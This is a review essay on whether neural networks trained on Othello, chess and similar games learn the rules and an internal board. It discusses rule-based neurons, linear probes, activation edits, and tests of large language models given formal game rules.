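A short game illustrates what the network must compute. Othello-GPT researchers usually letter the rows from the top and number the columns. Suppose Black moves first and the players choose C5, C4, C3, B4, A5 and A4. White then holds column 4 from A4 down to E4, while Black holds A5, C3, C5, D5 and E5. Black's five legal moves are A3, B3, D3, E3 and F3. This game is invented, but researchers have traced each of the steps below in the network on other games.

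OthelloGPT learns which squares are empty. Once someone plays on a square, it never becomes empty again, so the network only has to detect whether that square's token has appeared. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the token for the latest move marks its own square as occupied. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between places in a sequence, bring in the earlier moves.

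**Who owns each disc.** The network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. A companion case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one neuron, a unit that responds to a particular pattern. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the labels for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". In the example, where Black is about to move, this is correct for all three.

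The neuron's rule is only a heuristic, because it ignores the colours of the discs. A player who takes A4 may capture discs along the row or a diagonal but none in column 4. The case study covers 50 games. In 37, B4 and C4 both belonged to the player who had just taken A4, as the rule assumes. In six, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of the discs belonged to the other player but the neuron fired anyway, so it was wrong in seven of the 44 games where it fired. Later layers corrected the label every time, by layer 4 at the latest (counting from 0).

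The study also explains how the neuron stays inactive when B4 is empty. Three attention heads carry a signal from the point in the record where a player took B4. Without that signal, another neuron becomes active and blocks the first one. The researcher expected a similar mechanism for C4 but didn't look for it.

Even where this rule works, it is a small part of the calculation. In the game that the study examines most closely, it accounts for 20–25% of the network's change from uncertainty about C4 to the correct label. Two other neurons that also affect several squares below A4 account for part of the rest.

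**Which squares are worth considering**

A legal Othello move must be next to an occupied square. In our position, 17 empty squares pass this check, but only five are legal. The research project behind the case study found that Othello-GPT's middle layers score the illegal squares that pass this check higher than other illegal squares, before the network has separated them from the legal moves.

**Which moves capture something.** D3 is legal for Black because D3 is empty, D4 is White's and D5 is Black's. The project found neurons that respond to such patterns, each promoting or suppressing a move on one square. To measure how well they do this, the researchers used the F1 score,

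F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the neuron's activations in which one of its patterns is on the board, and R is the share of boards with such a pattern on which the neuron is active. On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons had an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns that the researchers counted.

That total seems to include patterns that can never make a move legal. Counting all 64 squares as targets gives 1,036 possible capturing lines, but 76 of them end on the four central squares, which are occupied from the start. The 60 playable squares have only 960. If the researchers used 1,036 as the denominator, the neurons covered about 81% of the patterns that can make a move legal.

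Some neurons respond to the move number, almost regardless of the moves played. This is useful because corners and edges are more often legal late in the game. In the last layer, pattern neurons mostly lower the probability of the moves they detect. The researchers suggest this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in a random game.

A single wrong label can produce an illegal move even if the network checks for captures correctly. If the network mistook the disc on D4 for a black one, D3 would no longer look legal, but F4 would, because the white disc on E4 would seem to lie between F4 and a black disc.

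### How much do these rules explain?

The neurons described above could be exceptions in a network that mostly works some other way. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search to find out how common such neurons are. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager worked on both this project and the earlier one.

The researchers used 6,000 games to fit a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about what is on the squares, what the last move was, and which discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow longer rules or do something else. For example, a move that captures three discs depends on five squares, which is more than four questions can cover.

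The researchers also replaced the well-fitted neurons in whole layers with their trees, because a good fit doesn't show that the network uses the rule. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply, most of all when the neurons were in layers 5 and 6.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons behave as their trees suggest. For each square, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons linked to one pattern, then compared positions with only that pattern to control positions with only the other. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

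| Effect on the probability of the legal move | Pattern whose neurons were off | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly contribute to the moves their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of cases, a move kept more than a tenth of its original probability after the researchers switched off the neurons meant to detect it. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other prediction mechanisms that their method misses.

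One candidate is a mechanism that tracks flips. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, defines rules by a direction and the number of discs to flip before reaching a disc of the other colour. Singh and colleagues report that Maar also found circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move across the whole board, and say that these circuits are not rule-based in their own sense of the term. A network with a record of the flips can work out who owns a disc from who placed it and whether it has since been flipped an odd or even number of times.

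This challenges the idea that we can read the network's method off single neurons. The A4 neuron could still roughly estimate which discs flipped while a shared mechanism carries the information forward. The case study easily allows for this, since its rule explained at most a quarter of one change on one square.

### Boards that share their next moves

A network trained to predict the next move may not need to track the whole board. Suppose it mistook Black's disc on A5 for White's in the example position. It would still list the same five legal moves for Black, because A3 captures B4 along a diagonal either way. The mistake appears only after Black plays A3. On the true board, this move also captures A4, so White can't reply at A2, but on the mistaken board A4 stays white and A2 looks legal. The sequence A3, A2 is therefore a distinguishing continuation.

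In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found errors of this kind in networks that predict Othello moves. When they trained the networks to report the board as well, the reported board was often wrong but still gave exactly the right set of legal moves.

They also designed a test of a network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it tends to learn from a small amount of data. If a network has learned to represent games as boards, it should treat two games alike when they lead to the same board, even in an unfamiliar task.

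1. The experimenters label every board 0 or 1 at random, so that any two move sequences leading to the same board have the same label.
2. They train a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences and have it predict the labels of others.
3. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.
4. They compare the network's answers for pairs of sequences.

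The test gives two scores:

agreement = P(same answer | same board)

separation = 1 − P(same answer | different boards).

A network that always answers 1 has perfect agreement and no separation. The labels are random, so even a network that uses the board perfectly gives two different boards the same label half the time. The researchers therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

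The Othello test used 210 ten-move openings that reach the same final board by playing the same moves in different orders, along with all their shorter beginnings. In ordinary random games, two sequences that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves, so a network could score well only by comparing lists of moves. This comparison is less useful in the chosen openings.

Of the five designs tested, four (the RNN, the LSTM, and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2) read a sequence one step at a time and update an internal summary. The fifth, the transformer, can look back at every earlier move.

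| Network | Legal-move score | Agreement, untrained | Agreement, trained on Othello | Separation, untrained | Separation, trained on Othello | Separation of boards with the same next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
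| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All five trained networks were worse at separating boards that had the same legal next moves. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks group boards by those moves. The grouping is only partial, since a network that treated such boards as identical would score 0 in the last column. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

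Merging boards that have the same next moves also can't explain most of the low separation scores. For the transformer, separation was 0.624 over all pairs of different boards and 0.625 over pairs with different next moves. These figures are so close that pairs with the same next moves can make up only about 1% of the total, and the network had trouble separating the other 99% too.

The transformer's results are also hard to interpret because the probe didn't capture something the model had learned about the board. Training on Othello left the transformer's agreement score unchanged and lowered its separation. But when the researchers then trained it to predict which colour has more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that hadn't trained on Othello games.

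Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores do better on such new tasks, but they report the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten trained and untrained networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on three tasks. The sizes match the paper's figures, but the negative signs mean networks with better combined probe scores did worse. An untrained RNN with an extreme score strongly affects all three results. The correlations therefore don't support the probe as a predictor of performance on new tasks.

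A simpler game in the same paper shows the incentive to merge positions more clearly. A player stands on one of five places in a row and can step left, step right or stay put. The only illegal moves are stepping off either end, so the three middle places have the same legal moves. All five designs scored 100% on the legal-move test. A predictor that always chose "stay" would also score 100%, because staying is legal everywhere. As in Connect 4, a network can get a perfect score without tracking the position.

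### Memorised games

The crudest substitute for the rules would be memorised games. Li and colleagues ruled this out for random games with the experiment that left out C5, one of the four opening moves.

The ordinary test had already made pure memorisation unlikely. There are about 1.9 billion legal ways to play the first 12 moves of an Othello game, nearly 100 times the number of training games, so most test games soon reach a sequence of moves that appears in no training game. The missing opening mainly adds evidence about the first dozen moves, where the network could otherwise have memorised many of the common sequences.

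The experiment removed sequences but kept the patterns that make moves legal. C5 and captures through it still appeared later in games with other openings. A network that memorised a separate check for each pattern could have learned all of those checks from the remaining games. The result also doesn't cover the championship network.

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network soon answered almost perfectly on the 60% of possible pairs used for training, but did badly on the withheld pairs. Much later in training, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose sharply to nearly the same level. Memorised answers could not have helped with those pairs, so by then the network must have learned something more general.

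An Othello version would remove a pattern instead of an opening, for example by discarding every training game in which a move at A4 captures exactly two discs down the column. Experimenters would then test the network on positions where only that capture makes A4 legal. A network that had learned a general capture rule could apply it there, but a network with a separate check for each pattern would have had no chance to learn this one.

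### Are local checks a substitute for the rules?

A network that uses many local checks could still have learned the rules, because a correct program can work the same way. A programmer can test whether an Othello move is legal with a few lines of code that check for a capture in each of the eight directions from an empty square. If a computer ran every case of this program at once, it would perform 960 checks, one for each capturing line. Someone who examined these checks one by one would find many small, local rules and might miss the short program that generated them.

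A transformer has only eight layers to process up to 60 moves, which favors working in parallel. We might therefore expect to find pattern neurons in a network that has learned the rules exactly, as well as in one that has learned most of them.

The A4 neuron is different, because no correct program would infer who owns D4 from B4 and C4 being occupied. But later layers corrected its mistakes in all seven games where it misfired. A set of unreliable rules can give the right answer every time if other rules correct all the errors. Whether Othello-GPT has the rules in the sense of the first section therefore depends on the result of the whole calculation, not on the reliability of each step.

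Freeborn separates the question of whether such a network understands its domain from how well organised its understanding is. On this account, a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to the domain and supports good predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, and Othello-GPT has some because it represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. (The experiments on the board representation are the subject of the next section.)

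At the same time, Freeborn argues that the understanding in deep networks is usually fractured. A scientific theory applies a few principles to many cases, so evidence for one part supports the others, whereas networks often have separate pieces for different parts of their domain. This description fits a set of Othello checks that a network had to learn square by square, where success with captures from A4 is weak evidence about captures from H5. It also helps explain how a network can be very good at a game and still have isolated gaps. But because Freeborn's account treats understanding as a matter of degree, we can't use it to judge whether a particular set of checks is complete.

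### Testing for a complete set

An experimenter could look for gaps by testing each of the 960 capturing lines separately. For each line, a program would search for legal games in which that line alone makes a move legal, then pair them with similar games in which the line is broken and the move is illegal. The network should rank the move above every illegal move in the first group and below every legal move in the second.

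Reaching the positions through many different move orders would again help show whether the network is missing a check or has lost track of the position. Random test games are a poor way to find missing checks, because some lines rarely decide whether a move is legal. Capturing six discs along one line, for instance, requires a line that runs from one edge of the board to the other.

Othello's symmetry provides another test. Rotating the board 180 degrees, or reflecting it across either long diagonal, leaves the starting position unchanged. Each legal game therefore has up to three other legal versions, with the legal moves rotated or reflected in the same way. If a network handles a position correctly but chooses an illegal move in a rotated or reflected version, it has a gap in its checks or in its tracking of the board. An experimenter can find this gap without looking inside the network.

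## Does finding the board inside a network show that it has the rules?

A network can represent the board accurately and still choose an illegal move, so finding the board does not show that the network has the rules. The board is evidence of the rules only if the network uses it to predict moves and gets the legal moves right in every position. Othello researchers edited a network's activations and showed that it uses its board representation. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that most of their chess networks do not use theirs, but their tests were less direct.

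### How a probe reads the board

Li and colleagues ran their Othello networks on partial games and recorded the activations after each layer, 512 numbers for each move. They then trained a separate probe for each square to predict from these numbers whether the square was empty, black or white. The network didn't change during this training.

They tried linear probes, which add up the activations with fixed weights, and nonlinear probes, which are small two-layer networks. The table shows each kind's lowest error rate across all layers, on examples held back from training.

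| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even a network with random weights preserves some information about which squares the players have used, so a probe on the untrained network can do much better than always guessing "empty", which is wrong for about 53% of squares. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong about 26.5% of the time, almost the same as the untrained network's result. Only a lower error rate suggests that the network learned something in training about who owns the discs.

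The comparison with the untrained network also tests whether the probe is calculating the board itself. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could calculate it from any network that preserves them. The nonlinear probe couldn't do this with the untrained network, so its 1.7% error rate on the trained network must depend on something that network had already computed.

A low error rate per square can still mean several errors per board. On a 64-square board, an error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square, and 9.4% is about six. The championship network's probe classified 90.6% of squares correctly, yet that network scored 0.00 on compression and failed most games with detours. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths also had probe accuracy above 90% but very poor compression.

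### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's board had no simple linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced this failure to the labels. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99.6%, from at most 75.0% before.

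Changing the labels makes such a difference because a white disc is "mine" when White is about to move and "yours" when Black is. To recover the colour, a probe must combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which no fixed weighted sum can do. A linear probe for colours can therefore identify the empty squares but classifies the discs' colours little better than chance.

So a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a board, since the experimenter may have looked for the board in the wrong form. Later work supports the linear result. Cao and colleagues read 99.4% of squares correctly with a linear probe, and they list several other studies that used linear probes to read game states, including *MetaOthello* by Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026).

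### Changing the board and watching the moves

A probe can read information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its board by changing the activations and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match.

1. They gave the network a partial game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black.
2. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe read the changed board.
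3. They let the network compute its next layer, made the same change there, and continued to the last layer.
4. They counted the legal moves on the changed board, took that many of the network's most probable moves, and compared the two lists.

The adjustment in the second step follows the gradient of the probe's error:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where x is the activations, p(x) is the probe's reading, B′ is the changed board, L is the error between them and α is the step size.

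The researchers tried this on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. They counted the illegal moves in the network's list and the legal moves missing from it. Together, these errors averaged 0.12 per reachable board and 0.06 per unreachable one, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 when the researchers left the activations alone. The network's list is as long as the list of legal moves, so each illegal move in it displaces a legal one and adds two errors. At least 94% of the lists for reachable boards must therefore have been entirely correct.

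After the edits, the network's predictions closely matched the legal moves on the changed board, whereas mere disruption would have made them worse. The unreachable boards are especially informative because the network couldn't have learned their legal moves from similar positions in the training games.

Nanda and colleagues got the same result with a simpler edit. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction from their linear probe to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had just flipped. Subtracting this direction from the activations for one of those discs reduced the average from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network also seems to use information about how the latest move changed the board.

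Both groups had to edit several layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the network may undo the change. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the disc's original colour after the first edit, but the change held once they repeated the edit in later layers.

Edits can also show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and measured how far the probability of the network's top move fell. For the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect from a network that imitates strategic play.

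### Is the board the only route to a legal move?

If the network always worked out its moves from the whole board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order often reverses in the second half of the game. From about move 30, the network's most probable moves were sometimes all legal in a layer before the probe could read the board correctly. This still happened when they required the probe to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

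They suggest that simpler checks may be enough late in the game, when few squares remain empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. For example, the network might check whether a square is empty and surrounded by discs. But editing the network's internal board still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in this part of the game. The internal board therefore affects the network's predictions, even if the network also has other ways to find legal moves.

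But the results of the edits, like a legal-move score, are an average over a sample, so they don't show that the network applies the rules correctly to every board.

### The chess evidence

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the board that a probe reads also has a functional role in chess, a hypothesis they attribute to Nanda and colleagues and to a 2024 study of chess networks by Adam Karvonen. They trained linear probes to read the contents of each square from the last layer of their networks. They trained the probe after the network in half of the cases and together with it in the other half, so that those networks also learned to make their boards readable.

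The probes trained afterwards were less accurate than they first appeared. On the Lichess network trained with next-token prediction, the probe classified 97.0% of all squares correctly, but only 91.8% of the squares that held a piece or where it predicted one. The joint probes on networks with large training sets were nearly 100% accurate on both measures.

One of the opponents attacked the probe by choosing the legal move that caused the largest error in the probe's reading of the board. If the network relied on that board, its moves should have become worse too. Against the Lichess network, this opponent succeeded in about 6% of games, compared with 11% for random moves. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54%, compared with 67% for random moves. The attack did make the probes less accurate, so a failure to disrupt them doesn't explain its lower success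 rates.

The comparison changes when we count illegal moves per reply instead of per game. Against the random-game network, games averaged 44 moves under the attack on the probe and 107 under random moves. The attack led to an illegal move in 13.4% of games, or about 6 illegal moves per 1,000 replies, compared with about 1.7 per 1,000 for random moves. Positions that mislead the probe therefore also seem to be harder for this network. This doesn't prove that the network uses the probe's board, since a complicated position could cause errors in both the probe and the move predictor for separate reasons. But it makes the attack's low success rate much weaker evidence against a connection.

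Training the probe jointly with the network barely improved the choice of moves. For the network trained on 10 million random games, the legal-move score was 99.86% without the joint probe and 99.85% with it. The opponent that searches directly for illegal replies provoked an illegal move in 44.5% of games without the joint probe and 45.2% with it. A probe can therefore read the board almost perfectly from a network in ordinary games, even though that network is about as easy to lead into an illegal move as one trained without the probe.

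This result is less surprising because the probe read the last layer, so no later layer could use an improved representation of the board. A network could learn to supply the board to the probe there without changing how its earlier layers work out legal moves. A probe attached to a middle layer would have tested the idea better.

The researchers also checked whether the network's illegal moves under the attack would have been legal on the board the probe read. If so, a mistaken board could explain them. According to the caption, their table gives the share of these moves that were legal on the probe's board, but according to the text, it gives the share that were illegal.

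The caption must be right. The table gives 2.3% for the Lichess network with a joint probe that reads almost every square correctly. If the text's description were right, nearly 98% of the network's illegal moves would be legal on the probe's board, which is hardly possible for such an accurate probe. The caption also fits the researchers' conclusion that the probe's board is closer to the truth than the network's moves are.

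| Training games (next-token prediction) | Illegal moves that were legal on the board of a probe trained afterwards | Illegal moves that were legal on the board of a joint probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| 8 million Stockfish games | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| 16 million Lichess games | 19.3% | 2.3% |

In at least four out of five cases, then, the network chose a move that was illegal even on the board the probe had read. This is the strongest of the chess results because it shows that misreading the board, at least as the probe reports it, doesn't explain most of these errors. The network may not use that board, or it may apply an incomplete rule to it.

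### What do the right angles show?

Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction in which changing the activations would most increase the error in predicting the next move, and the other is the direction that would most increase the probe's error. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was between 0.000 and 0.034 for all 24 networks. The researchers infer that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

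But directions with no particular relationship are also nearly at right angles when there are many dimensions. For two random directions in d dimensions, the average size of the cosine, ignoring its sign, is about

√(2/(πd)),

which is 0.029 for the 768 dimensions of these networks. The result therefore tells us that the gradients have little to do with each other at the last layer. It doesn't reveal any special separation between the board and the moves.

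It also doesn't show that the network ignored the board earlier. A network could work out the legal moves from its board in the middle layers and store them in new directions. By the last layer, the output would depend only on those directions. In Othello-GPT, the board remains readable even after the network no longer needs it. Cao and colleagues' linear probe was still 99.4% accurate after the last layer.

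The gradients are also noisy. In a random game, the error in predicting the next move depends largely on which legal move happened to come next, and that can't be predicted from the board. A joint probe that reads almost every square correctly has little error left, so the direction that would increase its error is weak evidence of how the network uses the board.

### Can the Othello and chess findings both be right?

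They can, because the researchers examined different networks in different ways.

| | Othello edits | Chess tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | Random | Random or skilled, depending on the network |
| Labels for the discs or pieces | Black and white, then "mine" and "yours" | Black and white |
| Layers | Several | Last only |
| Test | Change the activations and compare the moves | Attack the probe, train it jointly and compare gradients and errors |

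The training games probably aren't the main reason for the disagreement. Half of the chess networks learned from random games, and their gradients were just as close to right angles. The labels could matter more, since black and white were the wrong labels for a linear probe in Othello. But the chess probes were about as accurate as those in Karvonen's study, which used labels relative to the player about to move.

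The game may also matter. The best chess networks made illegal moves more often than Othello-GPT, and finding a legal chess move can depend on the exact positions of several pieces. A chess network could use its internal board for most moves and still break the rules about check.

The most important difference is probably which layers the studies examined and how they tested them. The Othello researchers edited the board representation early enough for later layers to respond. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit activations, and they took all their internal measurements from the last layer. Their results show that an accurate board doesn't guarantee legal moves, but they don't establish that the board has no causal role. Repeating the Othello edits in the middle layers of the same chess networks would test directly whether it has one.

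### Looking for broken rules instead of boards

A world model includes how moves change the position, so a probe that reads single boards tests only part of it. Cao and colleagues instead studied moves in Othello-GPT trained on random games. They divided illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without capturing anything, and playing where only the opponent could capture.

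They first measured how often the network would break these rules if it drew its moves at random according to its probabilities. Their graph shows 7.1% at move 58. The caption describes this as the probability of an illegal move at that point, but the appendix defines the curve as cumulative, so about one game in 14 would contain an illegal move by then. When they generated 1,000 games, 11.5% contained an illegal move, and roughly one move in 500 was illegal. The graph's figure is lower partly because it leaves out games after their first illegal move.

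The researchers then took positions from legal games and replaced the next move with an illegal one of each kind. They trained linear probes on the activations after layer 5 to classify the moves. A probe that distinguished only legal from illegal moves was right 89.0% of the time. A probe that also had to identify the kind of violation was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

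This shows that illegal moves can be detected from the network's activations. It doesn't show that the network uses this information to avoid illegal moves, because the probes read the activations only after the network had received the move. The probe also did worst on moves to occupied squares, which seem the easiest to recognise. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. A probe's accuracy at detecting violations may therefore be a poor measure of how well the network follows the rule.

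Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations change from one move to the next,

d = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖,

where zₜ is the activations after move t. It compares this distance with its usual value at the same stage of legal games. An illegal move tends to make the changes shorter than usual, so the detector looks for a drop between the four steps before a move and the four steps starting with it.

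They scored the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen illegal move as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detector scored about 0.68. It did better on empty squares without a capture (0.76) than on occupied squares (0.60). The overall score rose to about 0.75 when the researchers measured the distances in the best of the eight types of sparse autoencoder they tried. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

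The detector isn't accurate enough to find the network's rare mistakes. At the setting the researchers chose for the original activations, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. If only one move in 500 is illegal, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

### Do different networks find the same board?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network organises the board as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello and compared the models with one another instead. For each pair, they looked for a linear transformation from one model's last-layer activations to the other's. After this transformation, the average cosine similarity ranged from 69% to 97%.

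They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but the versions they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games their top choice was illegal 24% to 38% of the time. If models with such similar activations can make so many illegal moves, the similarity can't be evidence that they have the rules. Two models may also resemble each other because both record the same moves, whether or not either tracks who owns each disc.

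In the examples the paper shows, the models also gave neighbouring squares similar internal representations. This suggests they learned something about the board's layout, which helps with finding captures but doesn't determine which moves are legal. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate was below 0.1% for a single move. The rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves at a time.

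### What a probe adds to a behavioural test

A behavioural test can show that a network makes an illegal move, but it often can't show why. A probe can help to determine whether the network has lost track of the position or lacks the rule, provided that edits have already shown that the network uses the board the probe reads.

Suppose a chess network moves a bishop through a pawn. If the probe shows an empty square where the pawn should be, the experimenter can edit the activations to restore the pawn. If the network then chooses a legal move, it had probably represented the position incorrectly. If the probe already shows the pawn, and strengthening the pawn's signal doesn't change the move, the network more likely lacks part of the rule or doesn't use its representation of the board when choosing the move. In the taxi network, strengthening the signal for the correct intersection prevented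 some of the failures, but most remained.

Editing the board inside a network can also test positions that no legal game reaches, which a test based on move sequences can't do. But the experimenter must still judge the network by the moves it predicts after the edit, so even a perfect probe can't show that a network is sound.

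## Do large language models that are told the rules follow them?

A large language model doesn't have to infer the rules of a game from records of play, because its training data describes common games and the prompt usually includes the rules and often the board. Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps with long games. An eight-layer network has to work out the effect of 60 moves in eight steps, but a model that writes down the position after each move can take as many steps as it needs.

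Because the prompt included the rule, an illegal move means that the model either misapplied it or lost track of the position. A legal move is harder to interpret here, because the model may have followed the prompt or remembered the game.

### The seating puzzles

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on puzzles about three people and three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some of the six possible arrangements. A position is the set of arrangements that remain, and a further statement is legal if it fits at least one of them. Six arrangements allow at most 63 positions, so the automaton that tracks them is tiny.

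GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements left only one possible arrangement. But it scored 0.21 on the compression test, which compares different statements that leave the same arrangements, and 0.56 on distinction recall. Llama 3 (70B) solved 98% of the puzzles and scored 0.25 and 0.57 on the same two tests. According to the paper's text, every model scored 40% or lower on compression, but its table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B), which also scored 0.53 on distinction recall. The table is more likely to be right, since it gives a specific value with a standard error.

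A compression score of 0.21 is less extreme than it looks, because the researchers tried about five further statements in each position. If one disagreement is enough to fail a pair, a model that disagreed with itself on 27% of single statements would pass only 21% of pairs. A 27% rate is still high for such a small puzzle. The tests require the model to keep track of several arrangements at once, while solving a complete puzzle requires finding only one.

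These models are now several generations old, so their scores say little about current systems.

### Formal rules for 35 games

In general game playing, a program receives only the rules of a game, written in a formal language. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and checked their answers against an exact simulator. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025.

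The definitions describe a position as a set of facts, such as which piece is on a square. Rules state which actions are legal and which facts hold after each action. A fact is false in the next position unless a rule makes it true.

In one task, the models were given a position and a move and had to produce the next position. In another, they were given a position and had to list every legal move. The table shows how often the answer was entirely correct. Scores for single games are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 test positions per game, so differences of 10 or 15 points may be noise.

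| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, all 35 games | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal moves, all 35 games | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Next position, Connect 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| All legal moves, Connect 4 | 100% | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| Next position, Othello | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| All legal moves, Othello | 45% | 20% | 85% | 0% |
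| Next position, chess | 85% | 85% | 80% | 15% |
| All legal moves, chess | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the four models could usually apply a chess move correctly, but none could reliably list the legal ones. Connect 4 was much easier. A model that always listed all seven columns, like the blind guesser, would be right whenever no column was full, so a high score there is weaker evidence of following the rules than the same score in chess. Llama's 0% may exaggerate its difficulty with Connect 4, because the prompt asks for both players' moves and definitions of turn-based games typically give the waiting player a "do nothing" action. A list without that action would fail even if it named the right columns.

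The researchers also measured partial success by dividing the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number that appear in either. Llama averaged 0.973 for the next position in chess, although only 15% of its answers were exactly right. A chess move changes only a few squares, so a model that copied the old position unchanged would also score highly.

### Why is it harder to list every legal move?

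A model that has to list every legal move in a position, rather than name just one, must judge every possible move correctly, so the task tests both soundness and completeness in that position. The least-used-column predictor never makes an illegal move in Connect 4, but it would fail this task in any position with more than one open column.

Even a small chance of missing each move also makes a complete list unlikely. If a chess position has 30 legal moves and a model includes each one 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would include all 30 only 16% of the time, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 15%.

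Gemini's lists were better than that score suggests. Its average partial score in chess was 0.783. In generation tasks, Świechowski and colleagues give no credit to an answer that contains an illegal action. If they applied this rule to the lists, as their wording suggests, at least 16 of the 20 lists contained only legal moves, although just three were complete. Gemini would probably have scored well on the same positions if it had been asked for only one move.

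Another task shows even more clearly that a model can choose legal moves and still get the position wrong. The models had to choose five legal moves from the start of a game and then report the resulting position. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's partial score was 0.915, which is possible only if at least 19 of its 20 sequences were fully legal. But it reported the exact position only twice. The first moves of a chess game are easy to recall, and some of the errors may have been minor, but checking only whether the moves were legal would have missed them all.

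### What happens in longer games?

Świechowski and colleagues also gave the models a series of moves from the start of a game and asked for the final position. The table shows the share of exact answers across all 35 games.

| Moves | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.3% | 67.9% | 34.7% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 66.1% | 40.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 63.4% | 37.7% | 8.9% |
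| 4 | 78.6% | 60.1% | 37.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| 7 | 70.3% | 56.9% | 37.0% | 12.9% |
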